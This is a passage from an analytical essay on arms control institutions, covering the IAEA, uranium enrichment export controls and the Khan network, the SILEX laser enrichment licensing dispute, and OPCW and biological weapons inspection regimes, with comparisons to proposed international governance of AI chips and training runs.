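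| International Atomic Energy Agency, from 1957 | Only a small fuel reserve | Yes | No | Yes |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's dual mandate, to promote atomic energy and oversee its use, has caused less trouble than the US Atomic Energy Commission's. The agency has no reactor programme of its own to protect, and it does not approve plants, so it cannot approve an unsafe one. By promoting atomic energy, it also gives countries a reason to accept inspectors. However, the training it provides can be useful to a weapons programme.

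Events have partly confirmed what Lilienthal's group expected of inspection without ownership. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting for years. They had been checking only the material Iraq had declared. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret facilities. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015 that limited Iran's programme. The United States withdrew in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. So the agency could establish the facts reasonably well once it knew where to look, but the outcome depended on governments.

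Inspection has nevertheless done better than the 1946 report predicted. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more have the industry to make them. Alliances and export controls deserve some of the credit, and it is hard to say how much the agency deserves.

### Proposals to copy these bodies for AI

Wasil and colleagues compared the International Atomic Energy Agency with four other arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports to find lessons for AI. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with the field, and benefits that make countries want to join. This is sensible, but governments reached agreement in all five cases, and the comparison leaves out the Baruch Plan, which failed. It is therefore more useful for learning how to run an agreement than how to reach one.

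The most detailed proposal comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in 2025. He describes four institutions that would build on one another:

1. National regulators would assess the most expensive training runs before they start, audit large data centres and eventually decide whether a company may release a model.
2. An International AI Agency would promote research and share its benefits, and would also monitor whether the national systems met common standards.
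3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met those standards could import the most advanced AI chips.
4. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies.

Belfield's argument relies on the AI chip supply chain, as the 1946 report's relied on uranium. He notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power, and concedes that his case would weaken if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, changed that.

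Zaidi and Dafoe are less optimistic about the analogy because private companies develop AI, it is already valuable throughout the economy, and outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily. The Acheson–Lilienthal design simplified inspection by making a private uranium mine a violation in itself. A data centre full of AI chips may be serving ordinary customers, so an inspector would again have to determine what it is used for. Belfield discusses a partial remedy, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Theft is also harder to detect, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, while stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts.

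Belfield's plan divides power better than the Atomic Energy Commission did, because the joint project would train the models and a different body would monitor them. But the United States would lead the project, and the chip agreement would build on its existing export controls. China could reasonably suspect, as Skobel'tsyn did in 1946, that the international agency would be American in practice. The national regulation that the plan relies on has also weakened since Belfield wrote, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting rules in January 2025.

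Recent writers have mostly drawn modest lessons from the failure of the 1946 plan. In a 2026 blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, Signore Galilei suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The campaign group ControlAI wants strong international rules, but in *Cold War to Code War* it accepts that states resist giving up sovereignty and that any treaty must make doing so politically easier. Neither explains how partial measures would stop a government that refused to join.

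### One authority or several

The main argument for a single authority is that it would have the knowledge to regulate well. Engineers who build plants know how someone could misuse them, so a body that both builds and regulates plants can choose designs that are easy to inspect. It does not have to wait for another agency to share a secret or argue over whose law applies, and the officials who license a company's exports have also seen its safety file. Giving the authority sole ownership also makes the rule clear, because anyone else doing the work is breaking the law.

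Dividing the work among several authorities limits the harm when one of them is wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission had excellent experts, and some of them doubted its cooling rules, but their superiors were also responsible for promoting reactors. An outside regulator has less reason to ignore such doubts. Division also prevents a thief, a spy or a hostile government from obtaining everything by taking over a single organisation. It matters more at the international level, because a country that lost confidence in a single international authority would have no other body to appeal to.

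A regulator can gain much of the technical knowledge it needs by doing its own research. It needs laboratories and experienced engineers, but it does not need to care whether the industry sells more reactors or models. Congress recognised this in 1974 when it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office, so that staff could check companies' safety calculations with their own experiments.

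## Uranium enrichment: selling equipment while keeping the know-how

After Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, no single US agency controlled a nuclear technology from invention to operation. This division of control matters most for enrichment, because producing the fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*).

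### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The work a plant does is the total value of its product and waste, minus the value of the uranium it started with.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, though Acton's chapter in the Harris volume notes that some experts think a beginner could manage with less. Producing that amount at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 separative work units if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235. American power stations use roughly 13 million units a year, or about 140,000 for an average reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser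 Enrichment*. A plant built to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 25 bombs a year instead.

Reactor fuel is also a good starting point for weapons-grade uranium, because enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

### The layers of supply control

Besides a Commerce Department licence for any parts that other industries also use, a US company that wants to help a foreign enrichment programme may need three approvals:

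- **A cooperation agreement between the two governments.** Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires one for major nuclear exports. The president sends it to Congress with a proliferation assessment. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* explains, Congress has 30 days for consultation and 60 more for review, and has to pass legislation if it wants to stop the agreement.
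- **A technology authorisation from the Energy Department.** This covers drawings, training and advice, under rules known as Part 810. Help with enrichment needs specific approval whatever the destination.
- **An equipment licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.** The foreign government must promise to accept international inspection, protect the material and ask Washington before passing it on.

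Other suppliers have similar rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's guidelines ask members to get guarantees from buyers before selling anything on a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment, and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Most buyers must also accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, although the group waived this condition for India after pressure from the United States.

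The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on guidelines and then did not meet between 1978 and 1991. It resumed meetings after inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought centrifuge components from Western companies, and it added a second control list for dual-use goods. By then Pakistan had built an enrichment plant with European parts.

### How Khan took the centrifuge

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, developed the modern centrifuge as a captive in the Soviet Union and carried the design west in his memory, long before Pakistan acquired the technology. After his release in 1956, American intelligence officers intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to Wood and colleagues. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that he also patented his "short bowl" design. West Germany and the Netherlands made their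 centrifuge research secret in 1960 at American urging, and in 1970 they and Britain agreed to pool it in a partnership called Urenco.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan had only a limited security clearance, but his employers let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo and, in late 1974, asked him to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. By then he had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. A colleague grew suspicious and warned the managers, who moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan in December and did not return.

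Khan took designs for two kinds of centrifuge and, just as usefully, knew which companies made the parts. Pakistani buyers then approached the same companies, buying steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum valves in Switzerland and electrical inverters in Britain. Control lists at the time covered complete centrifuges but few of the components, so many of these sales were legal.

Workplace security therefore failed first, and export control failed next because officials had listed centrifuges but not their parts. Criminal law came too late. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If he was right,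 the governments suspected Khan early enough but chose not to act. Urenco's ownership of the designs gave it no protection against a state weapons laboratory.

Khan later used his supply chain to sell to other countries. Iran bought drawings and sample parts in 1987 and more components in the 1990s. North Korea received centrifuges. Libya received complete machines and drawings of a bomb, and ordered parts for thousands more machines. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. Acton writes that governments are believed to have dismantled the network only partially, and that Brazil and India may also have used designs taken from Urenco.

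### Sealed centrifuges

Urenco's governments generally refuse to sell enrichment technology, but they have made exceptions for the United States and France. The plants there use Urenco centrifuges on "black box" terms, so the operator gets working machines without learning the classified details. Urenco and the French fuel company Orano jointly own the manufacturer, whose own staff assemble and install the centrifuges. Local staff feed uranium gas in, draw the product off and watch the instruments. They have little reason to open a centrifuge, because the machines run for many years without maintenance and operators usually leave a failed one in place.

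The arrangement protects manufacturing know-how, such as how to make a thin rotor that survives years of spinning at very high speed. A host country that breaks with the supplier keeps its existing machines but can't easily replace them or build a second, secret plant. When the suppliers' group tightened its guidelines in 2011, it asked members to sell enrichment plants only in a form the buyer could not copy.

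Keeping the know-how while selling the equipment does not protect the enriched uranium. A government could seize the plant and rearrange the pipes so that gas passes through more machines in succession, which would raise the enrichment without anyone opening a centrifuge. It could also cut a centrifuge open, though it would need much more than a rotor's measurements to make one. Local staff also learn to handle uranium gas and run a large plant, and they can use those skills elsewhere.

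International inspectors also have to guard against misuse of the plant. They can do much of this without looking inside the machines, because the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of it. If a plant turns that tonne into 111 kilograms of 4 percent fuel and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 percent, the fuel holds 4.4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the waste 2.7, which add up to the original 7.1. A shortfall suggests diversion. However, measurement errors make the result less certain in a large plant, and the method misses uranium that the operator never declared.

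Safety regulators can oversee sealed machines if their staff hold security clearances. In the United States, these staff inspect enrichment companies and their contractors every year to check how the firms protect secrets, and the Energy Department certifies the classified computer networks.

Black-box supply has a good record, but all three buyers already had nuclear weapons when they bought their plants. One was China, for which Russia made an exception to its own general policy against selling enrichment technology. Nobody has yet seen how well a sealed plant would protect the know-how in a country that wanted its first bomb.

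### SILEX: a private invention becomes secret

Black-box terms work for a supplier that already controls its technology. Laser enrichment raised the prior question of how to control an invention made by a private company in another country.

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, two scientists at Silex Systems in Sydney, invented the process in the 1990s, according to the company's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. Uranium hexafluoride gas flows at speed through a chamber, where a finely tuned infrared laser acts slightly more on molecules containing uranium-235. *SILEX*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how this lets equipment downstream draw off gas slightly richer in that isotope. Repeated passes raise the enrichment further.

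USEC, the main American enrichment company, bought rights to the process in 1996. Bringing it to the United States required a cooperation agreement on laser enrichment, which the two governments concluded in October 1999. President Clinton submitted the agreement to Congress for review the following month (message to Congress, 1999). The State Department prepared the required proliferation assessment.

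In June 2001 the Department of Energy (2001) announced that it had classified certain elements of the process as Restricted Data, although private inventors had produced them abroad. After public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all, a 1998 rule had reserved such decisions for the secretary or deputy secretary of energy. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. They had reason to accept it, since they needed government approval to do business anyway and classification meant that anyone who leaked their trade secrets could face prison. The newsletter later called the case unique, then published a correction after an official recalled at least one other, which involved a similar laser technology.

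USEC gave up on the process in 2003 as too expensive, and General Electric acquired the rights in 2006. Its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for a licence to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

### The physicists' petition

The petition the American Physical Society filed in November 2010 would have added one sentence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, requiring applicants to assess proliferation risks. The society wanted applicants to consider, for example, whether someone could easily alter the design to divert material, whether a plant could run undetected, and whether it needed distinctive parts that governments could track.

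The company had already commissioned such an assessment for itself. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of authors' biographies. The company did not submit it, and the regulator did not consider it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed in a letter that its staff issued the licence on 25 September 2012 while they were still reviewing the petition.

The refusal came the next year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives several reasons beyond its view that such policy belonged to Congress and the president:

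- A company has no access to secret intelligence, so its assessment would be of little value.
- The government had already assessed SILEX in 1999, before letting it into the country.
- Existing rules on guards, secrets, exports and accounting for uranium already dealt with the risks at the plant.
- The regulator knew of no enrichment technology too small or efficient to detect. The Wilmington plant would need nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet.
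- Whether a licence might show other countries that a technology worked was not something the regulator considered.

The point about intelligence is fair, and a company is also a poor judge of its own product, but these are reasons to have someone else do the assessment. The 1999 assessment was a weak substitute because it supported a decision to bring the technology from Australia to the United States, whereas the question in 2012 was whether a successful American plant would encourage other countries to try the same.

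A secret plant would not need to supply a country's power stations, so the argument about size compares the wrong plants. A 2016 study cited by NTI estimated that a laser plant making 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year could be smaller than a basketball court. That output takes about 5,800 units of separative work, roughly a thousandth of the annual capacity of the commercial plant now planned in Kentucky.

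NTI's own comparison has a similar flaw, since it sets this small laser plant against commercial centrifuge halls. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp as saying that a centrifuge plant producing enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria. Lasers may therefore increase the risk of hidden enrichment less than their critics fear. Their parts pose a more distinctive problem, because lasers and precision optics have many ordinary buyers, while centrifuges need special steel or carbon-fibre rotors that governments control tightly.

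The regulator received 2,389 comments on the petition. Most were identical emails in favour, and only two comments opposed it. The commissioners did tell their staff, in a memorandum by Bavol (2013), to review the rules periodically in case unfamiliar enrichment technologies posed new proliferation challenges. Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society called the refusal "unfortunate" and said the proposed change would have raised the barrier against proliferation.

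### The Paducah plant

General Electric and Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant. Low uranium prices stalled the project, and the licence ended in January 2021, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission project page. Global Laser Enrichment, the company behind the project, now belongs to Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco. It chose a new site at Paducah, Kentucky, where the Energy Department stores depleted uranium from an old enrichment plant. Lasers could recover some of the uranium-235 left in that material.

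Global Laser Enrichment completed its licence application in June 2025 and a large demonstration of the process later that year. The regulator had planned to hold a hearing on the application even if nobody opposed it. In August 2026 its commissioners cancelled this hearing in the order *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026). They ruled that a separate proceeding for objectors would satisfy the law, and reopened that proceeding, which a licensing board had closed in July. An appeal by the Kentucky Resources Council was still pending.

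The regulator issued the licence on 30 November 2026. Licensing took 16 months, half the usual time for a commercial enrichment plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The licence allows the plant to perform up to 6 million units of separative work a year, more than the country's current output of about 4.8 million, and to produce fuel enriched to as much as 8 percent. The owners have not yet made a final decision to invest, but they hope to start commercial production by 2030.

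The review covered safety, security, environmental effects and safeguards against diversion. The chairman, Ho Nieh, welcomed the licence as strengthening the American fuel cycle. He may well be right, since the United States imports most of its enriched uranium, but the 1974 split was meant to keep this kind of promotional argument out of licensing. CSIS is asking for much more than the physicists did 16 years earlier. It wants governments to support a comprehensive public assessment of laser enrichment, because much of the debate relies on studies of older experiments.

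### Do supply controls stop the bomb?

*Importing the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, provides the best-known statistical evidence that supply matters. It examines cases of "sensitive nuclear assistance", in which one state helped another design a weapon, supplied it with weapon-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that did not. For example, France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China, and China helped Pakistan.

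The number of cases is small, however, and governments that badly want a bomb also look hardest for help, so some of the effect may come from their determination. Japan and Brazil both received sensitive assistance but did not build weapons.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries to ask whether withholding help would stop a country from developing centrifuges. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 of them had acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. MIT News reports his finding that the controls in force in 2014 would not have prevented the past programmes. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into reducing the demand for weapons.

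Kroenig's result does not contradict this, because foreign help can make a bomb more likely even if a determined country could manage without it. The disagreement is over how long it would take and how much it would cost. Kemp thought that a plant making material for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, with a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Acton puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at no less than a few hundred million dollars. The estimates probably differ partly because Acton has a larger scale in mind and partly because his figure includes the cost of learning to build a plant.

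The experience of the Khan network's customers suggests that learning to use centrifuge technology is difficult. Iran had centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade of linked centrifuges until 2006. Libya bought machines and parts but never had a working plant. Both countries might have done better with more skilled engineers of their own, which would support Kemp, but their cases also show that a stolen design does not replace the know-how of the people who made it.

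The usual reply to Kemp is that controls can be worth having even if they only slow a programme down. Acton thinks tighter export rules after 1991 almost certainly slowed programmes down. A delay gives governments time to negotiate, or a country time to change its mind. Controls also force buyers to use middlemen and false papers, which intelligence services can discover, as they did with the shipment to Libya. Acton compares international safeguards to a burglar alarm because they deter a government by raising the risk that it will be exposed early.

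This reply is persuasive for countries that still have to buy parts abroad. It is weaker for the countries that worry Kemp most, because a government that makes its own rotors and bearings doesn't place suspicious orders. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, doubted that one article would settle the argument but agreed that Kemp's conclusion deserved a serious debate. Early warning also achieves little if governments cannot agree on a response. The agency first found North Korea in breach of its obligations in the early 1990s, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

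## Inspecting companies that hold trade secrets: the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Measuring what goes in and comes out reveals less at a chemical or biological plant than at a centrifuge plant, because the same vessel can make a pesticide or a nerve gas ingredient, and the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax. Inspectors may therefore have to examine equipment, production records and samples that a competitor would also like to see. In the 1990s governments found a workable way to inspect chemical plants while protecting trade secrets, but they did not find one for biological plants.

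The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 but has no inspectors, even though a contagious biological weapon could kill far more people than a chemical one.

### What chemical companies declare

The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including ones not yet invented. To decide which factories to inspect, the negotiators sorted known chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their military and civilian uses. A fourth group covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to making weapons.

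| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except weapons | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
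| Schedule 3: made in bulk by industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

These thresholds exempt most small laboratories, but the lists have gaps. Chlorine is not on any of them and is not an organic chemical, so its manufacturers do not have to declare it, even though using it as a weapon is illegal. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after attackers used one against a former Russian spy in England.

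### Routine inspections and the Confidentiality Annex

A routine inspection works as follows:

1. The company reports its chemicals to a national authority, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. For bulk chemicals, it can give a range instead of its exact output.
2. The OPCW selects a site. It gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for a site in the Schedule 3 or "other" group.
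3. Managers brief the inspectors and show them the plant. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site but normally only 24 at the others.
4. If they need a sample, they can usually analyse it on site. They can set the instrument to search only for chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that it does not show the rest of the recipe.
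5. They write a report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets rules for handling confidential information. Inspectors may request only what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Plans and photographs of a plant can stay locked up on site. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets access to confidential information about its territory, and staff must keep secrets even after they leave the OPCW. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) grades information partly by how much its release could harm a company and give someone else an advantage.

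A company whose secrets leak has little recourse, however. The OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, and its disputes commission hears cases between the organisation and a member state, but not between the organisation and a company. The director-general can discipline the employee and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from legal action. In the best-known breach case, a 2020 OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had mishandled confidential information about an investigation in Syria, though no trade secrets were involved.

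### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. A country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The accused country cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, according to Wasil and colleagues.

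The accused country can still protect its secrets through managed access, a set of rules that lets a site hide sensitive details while showing that it complies. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

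Random selection works well against a large programme but poorly against a small one. Suppose inspectors choose 20 of a site's 100 rooms at random. If ten rooms contain illegal work, the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of entering at least one of them. If only one room does, their chance is 20 percent.

If a country restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way. It can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, though they can watch the exits. The country could easily sterilise a fermenter in that time, though it might not be able to remove every trace of a nerve agent.

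The United States weakened the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules in a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. By 2021 no government had requested a challenge inspection, and Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". A government that requests one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned about the site.

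### How trial inspections and the chemical industry shaped the treaty

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of suspect sites "anywhere, anytime". Its own military and intelligence agencies later worried about what foreign inspectors would see. Britain practised challenge inspections at its military sites in the late 1980s, and found that inspectors could usually check for chemical weapons without seeing everything. It then tried the same approach at civilian chemical plants. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed a less intrusive system, which developed into the final rules on managed access.

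More than a dozen governments also ran trial inspections of ordinary chemical factories. Before negotiators settled the treaty's text, these trials let companies identify what they needed to protect. They showed, for example, that inspectors could learn a good deal from a plant's pipes and records, and that it helped to agree in advance which areas inspectors would enter. The treaty provides for such agreements at individual sites.

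The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years and supported the final treaty. Its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they preferred rules they had helped to write. They also wanted to protect their export sales. Before the Senate voted on the treaty in 1997, the association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year.

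The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed. The industry's support may have been decisive, because the margin was narrow and opponents could not easily claim to be protecting companies that wanted the treaty.

### Trade rules against non-members

The treaty itself would have caused the export losses. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. For exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, the buyer's government must certify how the chemicals will be used and that they will not be re-exported. Chemical companies in non-member countries therefore had a reason to press their governments to join, even if those governments had no interest in arms control.

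The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The trade rules probably helped bring in countries that had a chemical industry and no strong wish for chemical weapons. They have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose governments have had military reasons to stay out.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden weapons

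Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it has completed more than 4,000 since 1997. About 5,000 sites are subject to inspection, so at that rate a typical site would be inspected about once every 20 years, though Schedule 2 sites are inspected more often. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. The inspections may still deter a government from using commercial factories to make weapons, but there is no good way to measure that.

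The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of military stockpiles. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. Members had then destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared, and the OPCW had verified the destruction. The United States finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, partly because people living near depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incineration and Congress ordered the army to find other methods.

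Syria showed that a government could lie in its declaration and continue to use chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500, according to Greengarden. OPCW investigators later concluded that the gas was chlorine and that there were reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force.

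UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has handled many lesser lapses successfully, using measures from informal clarification to technical help. Syria was different because its government was cheating deliberately and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but the government still did not disclose its weapons. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might need examination, whereas Assad's government had declared 27.

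The organisation has also failed to stop secret work in Russia. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over poisons used in two attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Better access to private factories would probably not have helped in either country, because the governments ran the programmes.

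### The biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001

The biological treaty had an even worse case of cheating. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, a secret Soviet organisation that employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for weapons. Western governments learned how large it was from two scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

Governments began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, in 1995. By 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, countries would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, and a new organisation would visit a random sample of the declared facilities. Members could also request an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. Supporters hoped that these measures together would make a government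 doubt that it could hide a weapons programme, though they did not expect any single measure to prove compliance.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the protocol even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) argued that inspections would detect too little. Only a limited number of plants can make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and these need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive substances, but almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to be building weapons.

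Mahley next objected that the visits would expose secrets. A competitor could learn about a drug company's market from the capacity of its plant and about its efficiency from the arrangement of its equipment. If the company covered everything sensitive, it might arouse suspicion, which a rival could exploit. Mahley also feared for the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. Six weeks later the New York Times reported on secret parts of this programme, including a plan to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax to test American defences. Inspectors could have found it very hard to distinguish such work from weapons development.

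A visit could reveal valuable secrets but no weapons, because a visitor can see how large a fermenter is but not what someone intends to grow in it next month. This applies much more to random visits than to investigations, because inspectors sent to a particular site after a strange outbreak would at least know what to look for.

Two weeks earlier, the former American ambassador James Leonard had defended the protocol at the House hearing where Mahley gave his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Leonard acknowledged the protocol's flaws but thought that completing it would make the United States safer.

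### The campaign to end the Australia Group's controls

The third American objection concerned export controls. Some countries that could not buy goods on the Australia Group's lists wanted the protocol to end the group's controls. They cited Article X of the biological treaty, which promises the "fullest possible exchange" of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries cited Article III, which forbids helping anyone make biological weapons.

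Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, describes a proposal led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China to make exporting countries grant a licence if the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. If the exporter still refused after consultations, an expert panel could overrule it by majority vote. Members would also have to "invalidate" existing export control groups. To justify a refusal, a government would in practice have had to give the panel secret intelligence, and perhaps reveal its sources.

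The importers reasonably objected that they would have to open their laboratories to inspectors while foreign officials could still refuse them a sale without publicly explaining why. A similar argument had arisen over the chemical treaty. In 1992 the Australia Group's members helped conclude those negotiations by promising to review their export controls on countries that complied fully with the treaty. But the group continued to operate after the treaty took effect, and importers remembered this when they negotiated over biological weapons.

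An export control group and a treaty can work together if the group covers the states that inspectors cannot check well. The importers' plan would have let a buyer's promise, the weaker instrument, override the stronger one. Mahley quoted a delegation that, in the week he spoke, was still demanding an end to the parallel regimes, which suggests that Tóth's compromise had not met that demand. The United States could therefore have rejected the demand without rejecting the whole protocol.

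### Why chemistry succeeded and biology failed

Industry's attitude is one possible explanation. American drug companies opposed routine visits, while chemical companies had helped to design the visits to their own sites. Some of the drug companies' hostility came from Pfizer's experience in 1994, when Russian officials visited its sites in the United States under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain. Pfizer found the visits intrusive.

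Chemical and biotechnology companies also had different secrets to protect. A chemical manufacturer can often hide its catalyst or operating temperature and still let inspectors test for sarin. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be the organism itself, and anyone who obtains a living sample can grow more of it. But the disputes over biodefence and export controls were mainly between governments, so industry does not explain them.

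Physical evidence explains more, because chemical weapons programmes tend to leave more of it than biological ones. A military chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, and the production plant is hard to disguise completely. Nerve agents also leave characteristic breakdown products. British scientists found traces of those from sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a 1988 attack there. A biological programme can grow what it needs from a vial and then sterilise the equipment. Anthrax also occurs naturally, so finding it does not prove that anyone made a weapon.

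But biological weapons programmes do leave evidence. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraq with records of its purchases of nearly 40 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have provided, because Iraq had lost a war. Their success still shows that combining site visits with trade records can work. Export controls can therefore do more than block sales, because licensing creates some of the records that investigators need.

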